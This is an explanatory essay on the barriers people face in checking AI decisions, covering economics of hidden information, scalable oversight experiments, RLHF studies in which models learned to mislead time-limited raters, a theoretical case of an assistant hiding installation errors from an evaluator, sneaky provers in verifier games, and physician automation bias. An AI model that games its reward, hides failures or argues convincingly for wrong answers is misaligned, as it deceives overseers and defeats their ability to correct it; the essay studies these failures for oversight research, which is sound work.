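# Why people struggle to check AI decisions independently, and what has been tried to help them

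## What an evaluator needs, and the two ways of lacking it

Independent evaluation of an AI system means judging its output without relying on assurances from the system or the company that made it. The output may be a diagnosis, a credit decision, a program, a mathematical proof or an answer to a question. The evaluator is the person who must decide whether to accept it. Doctors, bank staff and programmers evaluate the output of systems already in use. Hired raters evaluate output during a model's training, and their judgments shape how the model behaves.

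An evaluator is useful only if a bad output would have led them to a different verdict. A bank clerk who approves every recommendation because the software is usually right is agreeing with the software rather than evaluating it, and the clerk's record will be only as good as the software's. To evaluate an output, a person needs both the relevant facts and the means to work out what follows from them, and may lack either.

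### Two loan officers

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan to a small business, and a loan officer, Marta, has to confirm or overturn the refusal. She has twenty years of experience in lending and a free afternoon, but she can see only the applicant's name, the loan amount and the recommendation. She has no access to the file the model used, which holds account histories, tax records and a credit report. Joel, an officer at another branch, has a similar case. He has the whole file and the model's formula, but he has only ten minutes and has never studied statistics.

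Marta faces an information asymmetry because the system or its maker has information relevant to the verdict that she cannot see. Joel faces a complexity barrier. He can see everything relevant but lacks the skill, time or computing power to reach a verdict.

Marta and Joel will both probably sign, so their cases look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. A second free afternoon would do little for Marta, while the file might settle the matter within the hour. Joel already has more paper than he can read, so further disclosure would make things worse for him. A careless remedy can also replace one barrier with the other. If the bank gives Marta the file ten minutes before the deadline, she will be in roughly the same position as Joel.

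In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) gives three reasons why systems such as spam filters and credit scores are opaque. Companies and states deliberately keep some systems secret. Many people lack the technical training to read the systems they can see. Machine learning algorithms can also be opaque because of how they work and the scale at which they run.

People in Marta's position lack information because someone is deliberately keeping it secret, and disclosure would solve their problem. Joel lacks training, and a course in statistics or a hired statistician would help him. The opacity of machine learning also belongs with the complexity barrier, but no course removes it. A large model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and an engineer who can print every one of them still cannot tell from them why a given applicant failed. This case doesn't fit the two barriers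 perfectly, because the model does contain relevant information that people can't see, but nobody is hiding it and even the maker cannot read it. Outsiders often face secrecy as well, since many companies treat their models as trade secrets.

### Hidden information and goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists studied Marta's problem long before banks used machine learning. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes a principal who depends on an agent. The agent chooses an action that affects them both, and the principal can only decide in advance how the agent's pay will depend on what the principal can observe. This is difficult when the two have unequal information, which can happen in two ways.

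With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent did, and cannot infer it from the result because the result also depends on luck. A patient, for example, cannot check whether the doctor was as diligent as possible. With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see the action clearly and still not know whether it was the right one. Marta is in this position when she reads a recommendation without the file. Her bank may also have a hidden-action problem with the firm that sold it the model, because the firm promises that it tested the model thoroughly and the bank cannot see whether it did.

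Economists often address hidden information with incentives instead of inspection. One of Arrow's examples is a monopoly utility that cannot tell its heavy users from its light ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, light users would pay 10 above cost for a small package, while heavy users would pay 15 above cost for the small package and 20 above cost for a large one. If the utility charges markups of 10 and 20, heavy users buy the small package and keep a gain of 5. To sell them the large one, the utility has to cut its markup to 15. Users' choices then reveal which type they are, but the utility earns 5 less from each heavy user than it could if it already knew. A principal can therefore sometimes obtain hidden information without inspecting anything, but it has to give up some of its gains to do so.

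This theory does not obviously cover Joel, because it assumes that both sides make the best decision their constraints allow. Arrow came close to describing Joel's problem when he listed the theory's limits, noting that a detailed contract takes effort to write, understand and verify. He also noticed that doctors, who fit the model almost perfectly, do not charge by results. Professional ethics and reputation serve much of the purpose that the fee is meant to serve in the theory.

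Paying by results works only if the buyer can judge the result, and for some goods the buyer can't. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes the easier cases. Buyers know what petrol is, can inspect clothes in the shop, and learn about a wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. For example, removing an appendix is worthwhile only if it was diseased, and a patient who feels fine afterwards has to take the surgeon's word that it was.

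Car repair works the same way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, but only a driver who can read the wear on it can tell whether the car needed the replacement. Other drivers know only that the car runs, and it would also run if the mechanic had replaced an engine that needed only an adjustment. The survey cites an estimate that more than half of auto repairs in the United States were unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. That fits the idea that experts behave better towards people who can judge them, though doctors may also differ from their patients in other ways.

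The bank finds out whether an approved loan is repaid, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so Marta cannot learn from the refusals she wrongly confirmed.

Some institutions protect buyers who cannot judge for themselves. Warranties make the expert pay for a repair that fails, and separate pharmacies stop doctors from profiting on what they prescribe. Prices can also protect buyers in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model. An expert who earns the same margin on the cheap treatment and the expensive one has no reason to lie about which is needed, so customers who can verify which treatment they received can trust an expert whose margins are equal. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested this in simulated markets where language models played both experts and customers. Most of the AI experts set prices that visibly gave them a reason to always provide the cheap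 treatment, and customers stayed away. Customers also avoided the only honest expert, which was instructed to care about efficiency and had equal margins, so their suspicion protected them from fraud but also kept them from honest service.

### Checking can cost less than finding

Checking the model's work is easier for Joel than it looks, because he does not have to redo it. To check a sudoku that somebody else has filled in, for example, he makes sure that each row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9 once, and compares the grid with the printed clues. That takes a few minutes and no talent for sudoku, while solving the puzzle might take him all evening. His check is also fully independent, because he does not need to know who filled in the grid, how they did it or whether they are honest.

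Computer scientists make this idea precise by measuring how the number of steps grows as a problem gets bigger, as with sudokus on ever larger grids. They count a method as quick if the growth stays within some polynomial, such as the square or the cube of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. As Anthony Bonato explains in *The P vs NP problem*, every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds. Most researchers believe it does not, which would mean that for some problems, finding an answer is harder than checking one, whatever method is used.

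In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, settling a question in number theory that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The proof ran to eight pages. The Oxford mathematician Ben Green cut it to five, which an expert can check in a few hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). Checking the proof took far less time than finding it, but Joel could not check it in ten minutes, or in a year without training.

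Other claims take a lot of work for anyone to check, and sudoku supplies an example of these too. Some puzzles with only 17 clues have a single solution, and printing one is enough to prove that they exist. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire and colleagues, 2012) reports that no such puzzle exists with 16 clues, based on a year-long search at an Irish supercomputing centre that covered every possible solution grid. No single example can prove this result, so a sceptic has to repeat the search or trust the program. Many of the things people most want to know about an AI system are also claims that something never happens, for instance that it never turns down a sound applicant because of her postcode. One such refusal would disprove that claim, but no number of good decisions would quite prove it.

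Other tasks have no agreed test, such as judging whether a business plan is wise. Researchers disagree about whether judging AI work is generally easier than doing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), claims only that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve.

### Studying people who cannot judge the answer

To tell when evaluators have failed, an experimenter needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer, which the evaluators lack. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to get it that researchers call sandwiching. They pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who come in only at the end to mark the result. Cotra's main example was health advice from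 GPT-3, a 2020 language model that had learned a lot of medicine and a lot of nonsense. The question was whether people with no medical training could get only the sound advice out of it.

A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that an easy way to create the less capable group is to take people who could do the task and either give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. Joel and Marta are in these two situations.

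Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. "Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. The team needed no live experts because it used two sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers. One set, MMLU, consists of exam questions, many of them specialised. The other, QuALITY, asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Both sets created a complexity barrier, because participants lacked the expertise for MMLU and the time for QuALITY.

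Five people worked on each set and answered 100 questions with a chat model's help, then another 100 without it. They could not use outside sources. In each group, one person scored so high without the model (84% and 89%) that its help could add little, and the team excluded both people from the results.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
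| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than either they or the model did alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for it in the text. Finding the right sentence in 5,000 words could take the full five minutes, while confirming that a quoted sentence is there takes seconds. The exam questions came with no text to search, so participants restarted the conversation and asked again, or asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and watched for contradictions. This detects guessing but not mistakes that the model makes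 every time.

More worryingly, participants became overconfident on the exam questions when they used the model. Working alone, they were on average 54% confident and 57% correct, but with the model they were 80% confident and 75% correct. Even when the group's combined vote reached the highest confidence on the scale, 19% of answers to the exam questions were wrong, as were 12% of answers about the stories. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object. Approving a wrong output is called a false acceptance.

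The experiment was also easier for its participants than real supervision would be. They learned the correct answer after every question, so they could see which of their methods worked. Marta and Joel get no such feedback. The model was a 2022 system, far weaker than current ones, and nobody had set it up to mislead anyone. Eight people is also a very small sample, and leaving out the two strongest made it harder to see cases where the model's help adds nothing.

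A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that sandwiching would find a good method. The commenter compared the non-experts to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but cannot judge the drafting. People have had this problem for centuries, the commenter argued, and an owner who also knows contract law still usually gets a much better contract.

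Cotra also asked what to do once a model is better than every human at a task, leaving nobody to play the expert. Cotra tentatively answered that a method that had worked for people at several skill levels, in several fields, would have no particular reason to stop working just above the level of the best human. That may well be right, but sandwiching cannot test it, because checking the results requires someone who knows the answer.

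## Human raters who approved more wrong answers after training

Misjudging a finished model doesn't change it, but raters' mistakes during training do, because training pushes the model towards whatever they approve, including wrong answers they miss.

### How approval becomes a target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model to give answers that people approve of. People first rate some of the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Paying people to rate every answer during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times, usually without anyone reading the answers.

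*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption about how raters choose between answers. If a rater values one answer at *a* and the other at *b*, the rater picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Raters therefore pick the answer they value more 73% of the time when the gap is one point, and 95% of the time when it is three. With enough comparisons, a reward model can be trained to estimate the gaps from these frequencies. But the estimates reflect the values that raters put on the answers, which are the true values only if the raters judge well.

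In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three things that are easily confused: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score it gets in training. The algorithm optimizes only the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when errors in the scoring raise the score but the work gets no better. Reward hacking is often easy to spot. In one early case, a program learning a boat game steered in circles and hit the same target repeatedly for points, and anyone watching could see that something had gone wrong. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF also produces errors that people do not see.

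### Stories and programs against the clock

Their first task used QuALITY, the set of story questions used in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. Each question was cut down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. Raters were given the story, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The team hired 35 raters through the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

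In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. The raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who could program in Python. They had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts.

Like Joel, these raters had the material but too little time, so the human part of the study isolates the complexity barrier. The experimenters checked the answers against the work of people without a time limit, who had agreed on the answers to the story questions and written an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

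Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the stories. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the team watched how raters worked in a pilot study. Because the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude signal matched raters' verdicts almost as well (a correlation of 0.59) as the raters matched each other (0.63).

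Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Training barely improved correctness, but the raters' approval rate rose by 6.0 percentage points for story answers when training used the task-specific reward model, by 9.4 points when it used the general one, and by 14.3 points for programs.

| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
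|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The right-hand column gives the rate of false acceptance, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fair even if the model failed on harder questions after training.

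The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three set-ups, so the result does not come from a few gullible raters. The raters also kept up their effort. The story readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself, is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise.

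Before training, the model's arguments for wrong options sometimes contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. After training, the arguments were more consistent and had subtler reasoning errors. Their evidence also looked more authoritative, though some of it was invented and some was picked selectively from the story. The model's programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests, and the wrong programs now tended to pass the tests raters wrote. One wrong program passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to find.

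Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed signal caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. They then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had almost perfectly identified the bad programs of a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

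### A grader that had not read the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, grew out of a plan to build on this work. When the three researchers reran its code, their trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the training software, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average story has about 5,000. They estimate that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

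This changes what the story experiment shows, because the reward model had a severe information asymmetry, whereas the human raters faced a complexity barrier. The model under training could seldom find the right answer and would have gained little by finding it, so learning to sound convincing was almost the only way to raise its score.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is partly right, since people do rate long documents they haven't read. But a grader without the story can't look up a quotation, as a person with the story and three minutes could, so the training signal was weaker than the human judgment it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the paper never mentioned the missing text.

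They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2), the full story for both models, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it stayed around 50%. They then removed the story text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

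The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and included no human raters, so it doesn't show how often people would approve the repaired model's remaining errors. The programming result looks more reliable because the grader ran real tests. But the software also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. The safest conclusion from the 2024 numbers is that people approve more errors when a model trains against a signal that shares their blind spots and contains little else. The numbers are a poor guide to how much this happens in a well-built system.

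Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%. On a marketplace test set, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's existing beliefs. It also notes that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because its flattery had made it unreliable. Users could see that flattery and complain about it, but evaluators don't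 complain about errors that successfully mislead them.

### An evaluator who sees only the log

Lang and colleagues studied Marta's problem, information asymmetry, on its own. In their theory, the evaluator has unlimited time and chooses sensibly given what they believe, but sees only part of what the AI did. The researchers assume the AI gets unlimited feedback from this evaluator, and work out which behaviour standard RLHF would select.

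In their main example, an AI assistant has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, software that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. Once the drivers are in place, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with error messages switched off. With error messages off, a successful installation produces the same log as a normal one, but a failed installation produces a log that ends after the drivers, as it would if the assistant had stopped.

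Suppose the drivers alone are worth 1 to the evaluator, and the drivers plus CUDA are worth 11. A failed attempt leaves a mess that lowers the total to −4, and a failure that the assistant hides is worth −5. CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log ends after the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there and that it hid a failure. The evaluator therefore values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

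Normal installation is worth 11 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 3.5, and the evaluator sees this accurately. Installation with errors hidden is worth 11 half the time and −5 the other half, an average of 3. But the evaluator sees the −5 as −2, which raises the apparent average to 4.5, so RLHF will train the assistant to hide its errors.

| What the assistant does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value | True value, hard case | Apparent value, hard case |
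|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors switched off | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the hard case, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But when a log ends there, the evaluator is 90% sure that the assistant tried to install CUDA, failed, and hid the failure. Because stopping looks so bad to the evaluator, RLHF selects the normal installation, in which the assistant openly makes an attempt that will probably fail.

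Lang and colleagues name both failures. Their definitions compare an AI's policy, π, which is its way of acting, with the policy that is really best, π*. J is a policy's true average value, and J_obs is its average value as it appears to the evaluator. E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates outcomes, counting zero when there is no overestimate, and E⁻ is the average underestimate, counted the same way.

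- Deceptive inflation means that the AI looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*).
- Overjustification means that the AI gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*).

Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 and failures happen half the time, so E⁺ is 1.5, compared with 0 for normal installation. The apparent value rises from 3.5 to 4.5. The hopeless attempt in the hard case is overjustification, because it lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 and true value by 3.5. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

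Their theorem covers situations where the same events always produce the same log. RLHF selects the policy that looks best. If that policy is not truly best, the theorem states that it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that looks worse. This follows because, for any policy, the apparent value minus the true value equals E⁺ − E⁻. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That can happen only if E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

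A more suspicious evaluator helps up to a point. In the first case, hiding errors stops benefiting the assistant once the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure, because silence then looks worse to the evaluator than an open failure. But in the hard case, the same suspicion led to the hopeless attempt. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the assistant hides its errors would get the average right. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic and expect real evaluators to do no better than the one in their theory.

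They also tried to fix this by telling the learning system what the evaluator believed and could see. In small simulations, this led to the best policy in three cases out of four, though they attributed one of the three to luck. It failed in the first case above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages, so no amount of feedback can show how the evaluator would value each separately. The fix also requires somebody to know what the evaluator believes, which will be difficult outside a toy example.

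Showing the evaluator everything would remove the asymmetry, but real logs can run to thousands of lines, so the evaluator would then be in Joel's position.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check, rather than give evaluators more time or more facts. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times over and became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Human approval played no part in this training, so a model's work can become harder to check even when training rewards only correct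 answers.

Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover is rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do. After each round, a new verifier trains on a mixture of solutions that includes the latest sneaky ones. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejecting every wrong one from any prover of the same kind (soundness). Real models only approximate these two properties. Unlike the judge in a debate, the verifier sees one solution at a time.

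Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The contractors, who had played no part in the training, also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which had become subtler, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

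Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from this training a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. A developer therefore has to give up a good deal of accuracy to get the more checkable model.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to be easy to check. They divided the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The solver is trained only to be correct, and the translator rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. On a similar set of problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. Part of that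 gap may be because the prover in the original game had no room to reason before writing its proof.

The models were small and dated (Llama 2 again), and Kim and Lee ran no test with people. Such a test matters more than usual here because the translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong. About 43% of its write-ups therefore supported a wrong answer, and those help an evaluator only if the evaluator can see the mistake.

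Both versions of the game also need known correct answers during training, because the verifier has to learn which solutions were right. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would keep writing checkable solutions in subjects without them, but they trained only on grade-school maths, which has an answer key, and did not test this.

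## Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI that fails

In medicine, physicians have to notice if an AI system stops working once it is in use. The federation of American state medical boards declared in 2024 that physicians are ultimately responsible for the AI they use and should answer for any harm (Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). That policy assumes physicians can tell when the AI is wrong.

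### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The paper describes all the participants as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. Another 40% were residents, and 23% were more experienced.

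These evaluators had more of the evidence in front of them than Marta and Joel, the two loan officers, did. For each recording, they saw the patient's age group and sex, the spot on the chest it came from, and two visual displays of the sound. They could replay the recording as often as they liked.

The experimenters told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they set its answers by hand. The AI was correct on 90% of the recordings in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. They had run a pilot study to make the four blocks about equally difficult.

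Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own verdict first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Researchers call the second arrangement cognitive forcing because it makes people think a case through before the AI's verdict can influence them. It also let the experimenters measure how well people did without help.

Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided first answers did not get significantly worse, and from the second block on they were more accurate than the assisted ones. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so anyone who realized this could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite answer. Instead, 42% of the assisted answers in that block were false acceptances.

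Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the experimenters asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% reported noticing a decline.

Schlicker and colleagues had expected cognitive forcing to help, but in the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's verdict first scored 65%. With 24 people per group and ten recordings in the block, this is weak evidence that cognitive forcing harms performance, but the experiment provides no evidence that it helps.

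On five-point scales, participants' average confidence in their own verdicts fell from 3.39 to 3.04 over the four blocks, and their trust in the system from 3.40 to 3.03. Those who judged before seeing the system's answer became less confident in their unaided answers, although these were as good as before, and their confidence dropped sooner than their trust did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system doubted themselves instead of the system.

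### What a disagreement is evidence of

Some of this self-doubt was reasonable. Schlicker and colleagues don't describe telling participants the right answers, so apart from the mismatched displays at the end, the only sign that the AI was failing was that it disagreed with them more often. When a participant and the AI disagree, either could be wrong, and which is more likely depends on how accurate each is.

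Suppose a physician working alone judges 80% of recordings correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. There are only two possible verdicts, so when she and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is 96% accurate, she is right and it is wrong in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2% of cases, and it is right and she is wrong in 0.20 × 0.96 = 19.2%. They therefore disagree in 22.4% of cases, and the AI is right in 86% of those. A physician who believes the advertised 96% figure should usually defer to the AI when they disagree.

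| Accuracy of the AI | Expected disagreements in ten recordings | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% (first block) | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% (second block) | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% (third block) | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% (last block) | 8.0 | 0% |

By the second block, the physician should be trusting her own ears, but the only hint that the AI is failing is about two extra disagreements in ten recordings, which she could easily put down to chance or harder cases. This is an information asymmetry, because she has all the evidence about each heart but almost none about the AI's current error rate. Not trusting her own ears is harder to excuse in the last block, where there were about eight disagreements in ten recordings and the displays didn't match the sound.

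*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they would find it very hard to estimate these rates themselves. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, to share responsibility for detecting malfunctions.

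### Experience, training and warnings

Nearly half of the people in the heart-sound experiment reported no professional experience, so more experienced physicians might have done better. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience among their participants, but a mammography study that Sánchez reviews did find one. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real systems make far fewer errors than this one, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so we can infer little from these figures about how often wrong suggestions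 mislead radiologists in practice.

Automation bias can also make people miss problems that the AI doesn't flag. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, also in Sánchez's review, the median reader working unaided found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% with the AI switched on. The bias may have less to do with machines than its name implies. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

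Training might help physicians resist bad advice. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore recruited 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

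NEJM AI published the trial in April 2026. According to Ashoo's account of that version, physicians who received the flawed recommendations were 76% accurate, while those who received GPT-4o's unaltered advice were 90% accurate. The 76% average covers three cases with sound recommendations and three with flawed ones. If the planted errors didn't reduce accuracy on the sound cases, they reduced it by about 28 percentage points on the flawed ones, twice the overall gap of 14 points.

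Every participant in the trial had taken the training course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The trial therefore cannot establish Ashoo's claim that training made no difference to automation bias. As Sánchez points out, it shows that the course did not prevent the bias but leaves open whether the course reduced it.

In a more direct test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters using medical information from GPT-4o that contained hallucinations, or fabricated statements presented as fact. Ashoo reports that they caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. More senior physicians may do better, but junior clinicians see many patients.

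Qazi, Ali and colleagues next tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

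Such a warning likely helps by directing busy people to the cases that deserve their attention. It is only partly a step towards independent evaluation, because the physicians were relying on three models to check a fourth, and the light stays green when all the models share a mistake. Tests with planted errors can't measure how often that happens, since the other models may also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes naturally.

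### Explanations that a physician can check

Developers often propose that the AI explain its reasoning so that physicians can judge that reasoning for themselves. In a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, and correct explanations did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

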